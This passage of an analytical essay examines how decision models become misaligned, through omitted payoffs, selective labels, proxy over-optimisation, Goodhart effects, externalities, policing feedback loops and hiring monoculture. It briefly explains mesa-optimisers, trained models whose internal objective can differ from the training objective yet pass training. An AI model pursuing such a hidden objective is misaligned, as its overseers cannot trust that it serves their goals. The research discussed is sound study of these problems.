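### Missing goals and missing outcomes

A label can measure one goal perfectly and still leave out another. Coston and colleagues discuss child welfare hotlines, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The staff want to prevent both immediate danger and long-term neglect. A model that predicts only one of these may do worse on the combined goal than its test results suggest, a problem known as *omitted payoff bias*.

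Suppose staff have time to investigate only one of two families. The first has a 10% risk of immediate danger and a 10% risk of long-term neglect. The second has risks of 8% and 40%. A model trained to predict immediate danger picks the first family, but an agency that cares equally about both harms should pick the second. If the model and staff are then compared on immediate danger alone, an experienced worker who picked the second family is counted as mistaken. Omitted payoffs can therefore make a model look better than the people it replaces, because the comparison ignores other harms those people were trying to prevent.

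In the *selective labels* problem, the label records the right outcome, but only for some people. A bank sees whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Likewise, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

Suppose 1,000 people with no credit history apply to a bank. Loan officers interview them all and lend to the 200 who make the best impression, and 180 of those repay. Of the 800 they turn away, 400 would have repaid. The bank's records don't include the officers' impressions, so a model trained on those records predicts that people with no credit history repay 90% of the time. If the bank replaces the interviews with this model and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 75%, it will lend to all of the next 1,000 such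 applicants, and only 580 of them will repay.

More records from the same officers won't help, and the model will still do well on a hold-out set because that set also contains only people the officers chose. This failure is more like the college case than the ratings case, because the repayment records are correct but the pattern in them depended on a selection process that has now stopped.

Selective labels can also hide unfairness. Coston and colleagues describe research on consumer lending in which disparities were notably smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants.

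The bank does have application forms from the people it rejected. If those forms contained everything that influenced the officers, statisticians could use them to estimate how the model would do on everyone. The forms leave some of it out, so the bank needs something that affected who got a loan but not who would repay, such as whether an applicant happened to meet a lenient officer. Inconsistent decisions are useful for a similar reason. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) builds a formal model in which an algorithm trained on recruiters' past decisions can remove their bias, but only if those decisions were noisy enough. When a recruiter sometimes interviews people she would normally pass over, the results are evidence about whether she was right to pass over the others.

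A decision can also change the outcome that the model learns from. If an investigation brings a family help and the children do well, the records show a good outcome. A model that ignores the effect of the help will rate similar families as low risk and screen them out, even though they would benefit from the same help.

Coston and colleagues call these mismatches "misalignment", and distinguish misalignment of the target, of the attributes (the features) and of the population. They treat all three as threats to *validity*, which requires that a model predicts what people think it predicts. They reserve the term *value alignment* for compliance with the collective values of everyone concerned, and consider validity a prerequisite for it. On this scheme, the college and ratings models fail at validity. The commute model is valid, but that doesn't settle whether it is aligned with people's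 values.

### When further optimisation does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when it becomes harmful to keep optimising an incomplete objective. They describe the world by *L* attributes that a person cares about, such as wealth or health. The person's utility *U* rises with each of them. Because resources are limited, the only feasible states *s* are those where *C(s)* ≤ 0, and *C* also rises with each attribute. Once resources run out, getting more of one attribute means accepting less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value, its floor.

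The person can't list everything they care about, so they give a robot a proxy objective that covers only *J* of the *L* attributes that matter to them. The robot then changes the world step by step, staying within the feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and *U* is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

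Say the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being. Utility is 18 and the proxy is 6. Optimising the proxy might first bring all four values to 5, which raises utility to 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is then only 10, and it can still rise to about 14.1 if revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two fall to 0. Utility is then also about 14.1, which is lower than the 18 it started at.

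Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. Life with those attributes at their minimum may still be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any chosen level, whichever algorithm the robot uses. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be closed and bounded for every *u*.) The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough lower bound.

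The first condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, every attribute always uses some minimum amount of resources, and each attribute yields less utility per unit of resources as it grows. The last requirement is diminishing returns, so the condition isn't unusual.

### Can a hiring model do unlimited harm?

A hiring model's objective is certainly incomplete. Suppose a firm hires 100 of its 1,000 applicants and cares equally about how well they sell and how well they mentor colleagues, but the model predicts only sales. The 100 jobs are a limited resource, so giving one to a better seller may mean turning away a better mentor.

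However, the model doesn't meet the condition about floors, because it chooses among existing applicants and can't make any of them a worse mentor. At worst, the 100 best sellers are also the 100 worst mentors. Once the model has found the best sellers, there is nothing left to optimise, so the harm from one round of hiring is limited.

Stricter selection could still make the firm worse off within that limit. Let *x* be an applicant's sales and *z* the value of their mentoring, both measured from the average, and suppose people with sales *x* have average mentoring *βx*. Each extra unit of sales then changes the firm's true gain by 1 + *β* on average, which is a loss only if *β* is below −1. As a regression slope, *β* equals the correlation between *x* and *z* times the spread of *z* divided by the spread of *x*. If the two qualities are equally spread out, *β* can't be below −1, so selecting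 better sellers can't make the firm worse off on average. If mentoring is twice as spread out as sales and the correlation is −0.6, *β* is −1.2, so each extra unit of sales comes with an average loss of 1.2 units of mentoring, a net loss of 0.2.

So the missing quality has to be negatively correlated with the measured one and vary more than it does. This could happen, but a firm shouldn't assume it without evidence.

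The theorem doesn't apply to the health service, because it covers only proxies that ignore something completely. The service's proxy counts the needs of both groups but gives them the wrong weights. The theorem also concerns total utility, which fell by only 2% while group B lost a third of its places. It is therefore little help in assessing unfairness, which is what most critics of decision models worry about.

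A model can do more harm, and is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, if it is used for many years or gets more power over its surroundings. People without loans can't build up a record of repaying them, so a lender's early rejections may justify later ones. A hiring model that also sets pay or decides who gets training could turn good mentors into bad ones.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing the attributes missing from its proxy, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The other is to keep updating the proxy to include whatever the person currently cares about most per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement up to a point, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly between updates.

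A firm could try both remedies by hiring at least as many mentors as it does now and reviewing its label after each hiring round. But the second remedy requires someone to track every attribute, and the firm never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

### The right costs in the wrong place

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studies a failure that can occur even when the loss reflects people's values exactly. Suppose a missed case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor should then act whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Engineers often build this weighting into the training loss, so that missing pneumonia counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. They could instead train the model with an ordinary loss to estimate probabilities, then apply the weighting afterwards.

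Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on chest X-rays and on a standard set of everyday images, training each model five times. They scored both methods on the *weighted* loss, which should have favoured the models trained on it, but those models did worse in every task. For pneumonia, the average weighted loss was 0.805 when the costs were included in training and 0.749, about 7% lower, when the engineers applied them afterwards. The reduction was 27% for pictures of cats and 1.4% for infiltration, another finding on chest X-rays.

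Autor and colleagues explain this by separating a model's two tasks, learning how likely each answer is and choosing what to output. Weighting gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. With weights of 99 to 1 and only two possible answers, a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia as *q* should output 99*q*/(99*q* + 1 − *q*). For a patient with a *q* of 5% this is about 84%, and for one with a *q* of 50% it is 99%. The second patient is ten times as likely to be ill, but the outputs differ by only about 15 percentage points, so the model gains little from telling the two patients apart.

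The effect on actual decisions was smaller. Applying the costs afterwards raised a measure of the final classifications' usefulness by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all for two of the other X-ray tasks. Autor and colleagues used neural networks on images, not loan records, and left out fairness and changes in the data over time. They note that earlier work on yes-or-no predictions found no clear advantage for either method. A lender should probably estimate probabilities first and set its threshold afterwards, as the firm in the commute case did, but this research doesn't show that lenders who do otherwise lose much.

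Autor and colleagues show that a correct objective isn't enough. A model that could learn perfectly would make the same decisions under both methods, so the failure comes entirely from imperfect learning. They still call it misalignment because they define *external alignment* as choosing a loss function that leads to the best decisions by human standards.

### Inner and outer alignment

AI safety researchers distinguish between giving a model the wrong objective and a model failing to learn the right one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines *outer alignment* as the problem of making the training objective capture what the programmers intend. *Inner alignment* applies only to *mesa-optimisers*, trained models that themselves search through possible plans or outputs for the one that best meets some objective.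 It is the problem of making that internal objective match the training objective. Programmers can choose the training objective but not the internal one. Training selects models by their outputs, so a model with a different internal objective can still be selected if it performs well on the training data.

The ratings model, the health service's cost model and omitted payoffs are all clear failures of outer alignment. The college model can't fail at inner alignment in this sense, because it adds up weights and doesn't search for anything.

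Other researchers use "inner alignment" more loosely. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) first introduces it as the question of whether a system robustly fulfils the objective it was given, then gives the stricter definition. Under the looser definition, the college model is a failure of inner alignment, because the firm's objective was to predict performance and the model stopped predicting it when the visits ended.

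Autor and colleagues use the terms differently again. For them, the outer problem is to learn the probabilities from the data, and the inner problem is to turn those probabilities into predictions that reflect the costs of mistakes. A failure to learn the probabilities is an outer failure in their terms but an inner failure on the loose reading, so calling a biased model "inner misaligned" is ambiguous unless the speaker says which definition they mean.

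### Alignment as a gap

Two recent papers define misalignment without a strict notion of goals, roughly as a gap between what people want and what they get by optimising a proxy.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, use "the alignment problem" for any mismatch between what people want and the proxy that a system learns from. The proxy includes the data as well as the loss, so their examples include a cow detector that relies on grassy backgrounds and fails when a cow stands on sand. Their 2020 paper with Shammah defined "misalignment" much more narrowly, reserving it for systems that change the world in pursuit of an objective, which a cow detector does not do.

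They propose to replace the single proxy with many specific requirements. Each consists of a loss function, a set of situations and the highest acceptable average loss in those situations. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary roads and another rare hazards. Once a requirement is met, doing better on it doesn't count, so smooth driving on wide roads can't make up for hitting pedestrians. Developers train the system on some of the requirements and test it on others drawn from the same population. The *mis-alignment gap* is how much worse the system does on the whole population of requirements than on those used in training.

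Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing this takes. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1 and a firm wants to rule out a hiring model that misses more than 5% of its requirements by more than 0.1. By their formula, the firm should draw 120 requirements at random and test each on 35 new cases, for a total of 4,200 cases. A model that bad would pass all 120 tests at most 5% of the time.

This could catch the college model if some of the requirements concerned applicants who had answered an advertisement. But if every requirement used managers' ratings to measure performance, the ratings model would pass them all. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that their guarantees apply only to the chosen requirements, and that finding requirements that reflect people's intentions remains an open problem.

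*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the gap between what developers want and what a trained model does into outer and inner misalignment. Outer misalignment is the difference between the objective and what the developers wanted. Inner misalignment is the sum of three errors that make a trained model fall short of the best possible one, even when the objective is perfect. The model can represent only some rules (approximation error), it learns from limited and often biased data (estimation error), and training stops before finding the best rule (optimisation error).

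They then connect the gap to *Goodhart's law*, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose 1,000 applicants take a skills test. Ten of them have bought the answers and are useless at the job, but they are the only ones to get full marks. Everyone else's score reflects their ability. If the firm hires the top 200, 5% of its recruits are cheats, but if it hires only the top 10, all of them are.

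Mathematicians have studied when selecting on a measure *M* fails to serve the true goal *G*. The outcome depends mostly on whether extreme values are more common in *G* or in the discrepancy *ξ* = *M* − *G*. If they are more common in *G*, selecting on *M* remains useful. As extreme discrepancies become more common, further selection first stops helping and then does harm, because the cases with the highest *M* are mostly those with the largest discrepancies. The proofs cover only certain families of distributions.

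Maier and colleagues argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, whose goals are complex and can go wrong in many ways. Since nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation it takes to cause harm, they want a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. This argument is weaker for a loan model. A lender that accepts half its applicants selects only mildly, and it can check its predictions against actual repayments, at least among the people it lends to. The argument is stronger for a model meant to find the sickest patients or the ablest applicants, because nobody can measure sickness or ability directly.

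### Is every error misalignment?

Maier and colleagues accept that the gap is never zero in practice, so if any gap counts as misalignment, every trained model is misaligned. Suppose the best possible rule for a lender is wrong about 10% of borrowers, and a model trained on 500 past loans is wrong about 12%. The model is misaligned by two percentage points. With 50,000 loans the gap might fall to a fifth of a point, and the model would still be misaligned. Most people would say the lender just needed more data.

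The definition doesn't quite cover every error, since it excludes the 10% of mistakes that no rule could avoid. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's thresholds also let a developer ignore small shortfalls. But neither exclusion separates errors caused by a small sample from errors caused by a prejudiced manager.

A better dividing line is whether the gap would close with unlimited data *of the same kind* and perfect training. The error from having only 500 loans would disappear. So would the problem that Autor and colleagues found, so that problem is one of inefficient training. The college model would still hire by college after a million records from the years of the recruiters' visits, and the bank would still misjudge people without a credit history. The ratings and cost models would only reproduce their labels more accurately. This test therefore groups shortcuts with bad labels and excludes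 ordinary noise.

Maier and colleagues could reply that it is safer to treat all gaps as misalignment, because a gap that looks harmless may become dangerous under stronger optimisation. That is reasonable for a system whose developers keep making it more powerful, but less so for a model that sorts a fixed pool of applicants.

A more serious objection to the test is that it also covers failures that have nothing to do with AI. A pollster who phones only people with landlines won't get a better forecast by making more calls, but nobody calls the poll misaligned. Statisticians would say it has a biased sample, and Coston and colleagues would say it lacks validity. The gap definition does unify the college and ratings cases, but mostly by renaming problems that statisticians already recognised. Alignment research adds an account of how such gaps can grow when a system optimises hard or acts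 on the world, and simple decision models do relatively little of either.

The definition also requires someone to specify the true objective. Data about who stays in the job cannot show whether that objective includes the interests of the commuters the firm rejects.

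## When the operator is satisfied and others bear the cost

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, say that a system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The commute model has direct alignment, but it is harder to say whether it has social alignment.

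Direct alignment takes three steps, and delegation can fail at any of them. The operator has to work out what it wants, convey that to the system, and get the system to turn it into the right actions. The ratings model failed at the second step because its label was wrong. The college model failed at the third, since Korinek and Balwit count working reliably in conditions unlike those of training as part of that step. They note that some people don't consider such failures misalignment. Social alignment takes the same three steps, but the goals are society's.

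In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted develops a résumé screener. He wants to avoid racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The model infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are still biased. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of direct alignment, specifically of implementation. One could equally say that Ted never conveyed his goal, since leaving race out of the data doesn't train the model to avoid bias.

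In another example, Mark develops a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. He finds that it greatly increases political polarisation but doesn't change course. The model does what he wants, so this is a failure of social alignment.

Suppose that Ted doesn't care about racial bias, and left race out only because the column was full of gaps. The model has the same weights and rejects the same people, but it no longer fails its operator, so the only failure left is social. Korinek and Balwit make a similar change to Mark's story. In their second version, the polarisation dismays him, and they treat the case as a direct failure, in which he gave the system too narrow a goal.

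Direct misalignment therefore depends on the operator's standards as well as the model. Shah and colleagues say that one can assess misalignment by examining the system. An auditor who examined Ted's model could show that it uses addresses as a substitute for race, but would have to ask Ted whether that was a failure of direct alignment. Awkwardly, an operator like Ted could remove a direct misalignment overnight by lowering his standards, without changing the model.

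### Choosing between two models

Suppose a firm can buy one of two hiring models. Model P would earn the firm $200,000 a year and cost applicants $500,000, after subtracting what others gain by being hired in place of those rejected. Model Q would earn the firm $150,000 and cost applicants $100,000, measured the same way. The firm picks P because P earns it $50,000 more. But counting both the firm and the applicants, P causes a net loss of $300,000 and Q a net gain of $50,000, so Q is better for society.

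The applicants' loss is an externality. Korinek and Balwit use that word only for effects that people haven't agreed to and aren't compensated for. Switching to Q would save the applicants $400,000. They could in principle pay the firm $50,000 to switch and still be far better off, but they don't know each other, and most will never learn which model rejected them.

A tax could also change the firm's choice. If the firm has to pay a share *s* of the applicants' losses, P is worth 200,000 − 500,000*s* to it and Q is worth 150,000 − 100,000*s*. It will prefer Q once *s* is above 12.5%, so even a rough, fairly low charge would work. If the firm pays for the full harm, Q still earns it $50,000. A ban on any model that harms applicants would lose this gain. Korinek and Balwit say that social alignment requires weighing externalities properly, not necessarily reducing them to zero.

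Adding up dollars treats a dollar as equally important to the firm and to a rejected applicant. Other measures of social welfare give more weight to the worst off, and people disagree about which measure is right. Since there is no reliable way to combine everyone's preferences into one coherent ranking, Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial one. They call a system socially misaligned if its choices contradict what society generally agrees on.

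This makes their concept narrower than it first appears. Most people agree that employers shouldn't discriminate by race, so Ted's model is socially misaligned whether or not he cares. There is no such agreement about people with long commutes. Korinek and Balwit also discuss a corporation whose AI takes customers from a rival. They consider the AI socially aligned despite the large externality, because society permits competition. By the same reasoning, the commute model harms applicants who live far away but probably isn't socially misaligned, unless those applicants mostly belong to a group that society has agreed to protect.

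### Side effects and externalities

AI safety researchers had a related concept before Korinek and Balwit wrote. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, includes "negative side effects" among the ways that AI systems cause accidents. It defines an accident as a harmful and unexpected result of a system whose designer intended a different outcome. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the example of a negative side effect in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase.

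If the vase belongs to the robot's owner, breaking it is a side effect but not an externality, because the owner bears the loss and would gladly have a more careful robot. If the robot instead empties its dirty water into a neighbour's garden, and the owner knows and doesn't mind, that is an externality but not an accident. A better description of the task could save the vase, but protecting the neighbour requires giving them some power over the owner. The commute model resembles the dirty water case, at least once the firm knows whom the model is rejecting. In Mark's case, polarisation was an externality throughout, but it was a side effect only until he found out about it.

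*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the agenda's problems with real cases. Its example of side effects is a lawsuit against Netflix, which had released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. The contest made recommendations more accurate but exposed subscribers' private records. The subscribers could sue because American law protects video records unusually well. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that protection, and point out that companies have done little about screen addiction, which carries less legal risk.

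Their other cases involve failures that better technology alone wouldn't have prevented. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to review drivers' behaviour but rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The company got the data from the test drives, while pedestrians who hadn't consented to the tests bore part of the risk.

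Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should stop assuming that designers are benevolent. Their few hand-picked cases can't show how often that assumption fails, and one involves no obvious conflict between the operator's interests and other people's. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on a version of IBM's Watson that learned from guidelines and journals instead of patient records. No doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients, so the centre itself bore much of the cost. The Netflix case supports their conclusion better, because the company gained from what harmed its subscribers.

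### LaCroix's three axes

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, combines these concerns in one framework. He starts from the economics of delegation, in which a *principal* gives a task to an *agent*, and describes three axes along which the result can go wrong:

- The *objectives* axis concerns how well the system's formal objective captures what the principal wants.
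- The *information* axis concerns how well people can observe, understand and check the system.
- The *principals* axis concerns whose interests count. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who build, run, use or profit from a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects.

The three hiring models fit these axes quite well. The ratings model had the wrong objective. The college model belongs mainly on the information axis because the firm didn't know that its model depended on the recruiters' visits. LaCroix puts failures under changed conditions on this axis. The commute model belongs on the principals axis because it serves the firm but harms the applicants. Progress on one axis does not necessarily help on another.

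Like Jha and colleagues, LaCroix treats alignment as a relation. He wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve it. He also expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect more kinds of people. Even a narrow hiring model can be used by hundreds of employers.

He also argues that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment for complex objectives, because anyone with a good measure could use it to build a better objective. This seems too strong, since a good measure may be too expensive to use widely. A few hundred medical examinations might be enough to show how far the health service's cost model departs from need, but too few to train a replacement.

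### Feedback loops

LaCroix uses predictive policing to show how the axes interact. A police department wants to reduce crime, but its model learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where police have already been. The model sends more police to those places, where they make more arrests, which then go into the data.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyse this loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, a city has one police officer and two areas, A and B, represented by red and black balls in an urn. Each day the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds a ball of the same colour. The department therefore gains evidence only about the area the officer visited.

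If both areas have the same crime rate, luck determines how the officer's time is split in the long run. With one ball of each colour at the start, a 90–10 split is as likely as an even one. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually spends almost all of the time in B, though B has only about 52% of the crime.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer is. Let *d* be the rate at which a visiting officer discovers crimes in an area and *r* the rate at which residents report them. Let *w_d* and *w_r* be the weights the model gives to discoveries and reports, which add up to 1. The long-run share of visits to A is the solution between 0 and 1 of

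w_d(d_B − d_A)x² − [w_d(d_B − d_A) + w_r(r_A + r_B)]x + w_r r_A = 0.

Suppose residents report crimes at the same 10% and 11% rates. B gets 91% of the visits if reports have a weight of 1%, 62% at a weight of 10%, and 54% at 50%, which is close to its fair share. As Ensign and colleagues say, reports can't remove the distortion, but in this example they can make it small if residents of both areas are equally willing to call the police. Ensign and colleagues also show how to adjust the incoming data so that the feedback loop doesn't run away.

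If the department wants patrols to match crime, the loop is a failure of direct alignment, but the department may be satisfied because newly discovered crimes seem to confirm the predictions. Residents are harmed, since an offender in B is much more likely to be caught than one in A. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) cites such loops as evidence that alignment is a property of whole institutions, because an algorithm that looks fair in isolation can still produce an unfair system. The theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that a model does not influence its data.

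Evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems in Baltimore and found that bias grew over time in most scenarios. PredPol, a commercial system, was generally the fairest and most accurate, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios. A fairness test at launch could therefore favour a system whose bias grows quickly.

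In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) looked for racial bias in arrest data from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. According to Police1's *Study*, a trade-press report, predictive policing didn't lead to racially biased arrests. The trial is better evidence about real patrols than any simulation, but it may have been too short to reveal a feedback loop that takes years to develop. If ordinary patrols were already biased, an equally biased system would look harmless by comparison.

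### One screener, many employers

Feedback loops can concentrate harm on one place. When many employers use the same or similar screening algorithms, a situation called *algorithmic monoculture*, the harm may instead be concentrated on particular people whom every employer rejects.

Monoculture can also hurt the employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this using a model in which two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or on an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, including any mistakes. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the firms hire weaker candidates overall than if both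 had kept their recruiters.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates in turn, and one candidate is outstanding. A recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. When either fails to rank her first, it is equally likely to rank her second or third. If each firm uses its own recruiter, one of the firms hires her 88% of the time, because the second recruiter often corrects the first one's mistake. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her 85% of the time, because both miss her whenever it ranks her last.

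Neither firm will go back to its recruiter, though. If its rival uses a recruiter, a firm raises its chance of hiring her from 44% to 50.5% by adopting the algorithm. If the rival already uses the algorithm, adopting it raises the chance from 40.5% to 42.5%. Each firm's choice is sensible, but it lowers the other's chance of hiring her.

The size of this loss depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes earlier work in which monoculture can make firms worse off but applicants better off on average.

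*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real applicants. It uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games, covering about 4 million applications to 156 employers. The models recommended about 58% of applicants for the average position. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of them, the figure would have been about 3%. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but a more careful calculation in the study also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would predict.

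When Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But they estimated that applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Correlated rejections aren't necessarily mistakes, since employers who all judged ability perfectly would also agree. Bommasani and colleagues try to isolate the vendor's effect by comparing their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, whose decisions looked independent. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed much of the variation in ability that might lead real employers to agree. So part of the difference between the two datasets may come from the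 experiment's design.

The problem may persist even if employers use different vendors. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that outcomes become more alike when systems share components, such as training data. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) finds similar patterns in several kinds of deployed system and reports that improving the models mostly doesn't reduce them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes.

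*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the worry about exclusion is mostly misplaced. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 will go without whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A candidate the first firm narrowly rejects will be at the top of the shared ranking when the next firm hires. Monoculture changes who misses out but not how many. It may also make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one algorithm to inspect.

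This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture destroys jobs, but it counts only one round of hiring. Over ten rounds with a fixed shared ranking, the same 10 people could go without a job every time. With varied algorithms, the losses would probably be spread more widely. If ten rounds without work are more than ten times as bad as one, as seems likely, monoculture does more harm even though the number of jobs is the same.

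### Making operators pay

Taxes can make operators consider harm to others, but for American employers, liability for *disparate impact* under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is more important. An employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, such as people of one race, even if nobody intended that effect. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but may still lose if it refused a less discriminatory alternative.

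Regulators use the *four-fifths rule* as an initial check. If a screener passes 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below 0.8 and can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. Pymetrics passed this check easily when all its positions were pooled, with rates of 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of them. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. This happened even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model and its games don't ask about race, so it is in much the same position as the Ted who cares.

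Liability can change the firm's choice between P and Q. Suppose P carries a 25% chance of a $250,000 payout and Q carries none. P's expected liability is $62,500, more than its advantage of $50,000, so the firm picks Q. If weaker enforcement reduces the chance to 10%, the expected liability falls to $25,000 and the firm goes back to P. The Ted who doesn't care about race would also want the bias gone if he feared a lawsuit, and his unchanged model would again be a failure of direct alignment.

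Many externalities fall outside disparate-impact law. It doesn't protect commuters as a group, although they may have a claim if distance from the office is closely linked to race. It also doesn't cover a model that harms every group equally.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, and workers can still bring their own lawsuits, as some have over particular products. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on future policy remained unclear. New York City regulates hiring algorithms directly through Local Law 144 of 2021. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has limited effect because employers have discretion over whether it covers them.

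The European Union prohibits *indirect discrimination*, which is similar to disparate impact, unless the employer can objectively justify the practice. The EU's AI Act also classes hiring systems as high-risk by default. Bommasani and colleagues expected the resulting duties to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. At the end of 2026, European employers must comply with discrimination law but not yet with the Act's high-risk duties.

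### Is a conflict of interests a fault?

It may seem odd to call the commute model misaligned when it does what the firm bought it to do, just as it would be odd to call a factory's pipes faulty because the factory dumps waste in a river to save money. The term "misaligned" suggests that engineers should look for a defect, and it draws attention away from the firm, which chose the objective and benefits from it.

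Those who use the word broadly don't intend this. Korinek and Balwit separate social from direct alignment because conflicts between operators and society call for governance more than for better implementation. LaCroix considers talk of "solving" alignment a category mistake. But someone who hears only that a model is misaligned won't know this, so the objection is right about the unqualified word. It is much weaker against the statement that the commute model is misaligned *with the applicants' interests*, because that wording makes clear whose interests conflict with the firm's.

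Engineers still have a role, because society can't ask the firm to use model Q until someone has built it and estimated applicants' losses under both models. Sometimes the conflict nearly disappears, as when the employer Passi and Barocas describe finds another target that serves the business equally well with a smaller disparity. The conflict remains with P and Q because the better choice for society costs the firm $50,000, and improving either model doesn't settle who should bear that loss.

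## Laboratory experiments on learned shortcuts

The college model was trained on accurate records but still learned a rule that later failed. Researchers have reproduced this kind of failure in the laboratory, in image classifiers and game-playing programs. They usually plant the misleading cue themselves, so they know which rule the model should have learned and can measure how badly it performs when the cue stops working.

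### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds image set by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds from another collection. A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, waterbirds appear mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land.

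Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the usual way, by minimising its average loss. It correctly classified 97.3% of new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, but only 60.0% of those in the worst combination of bird and background. This failure barely lowers the average because the unusual combinations are so rare. The network can misclassify 40% of a group that makes up 1.2% of the images and add less than half a percentage point to its overall error rate.

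Another of their tasks is closer to decisions about people. A network classifies celebrities in photographs as blond or dark-haired. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy in the worst group was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The training results showed no sign of the problem. Both networks classified at least 99.9% of their training images correctly, even in the worst group. The bird network had probably memorised the few exceptions and relied on the background for the other images, but memorising 56 pictures doesn't help a network classify a new picture of a duck in a field.

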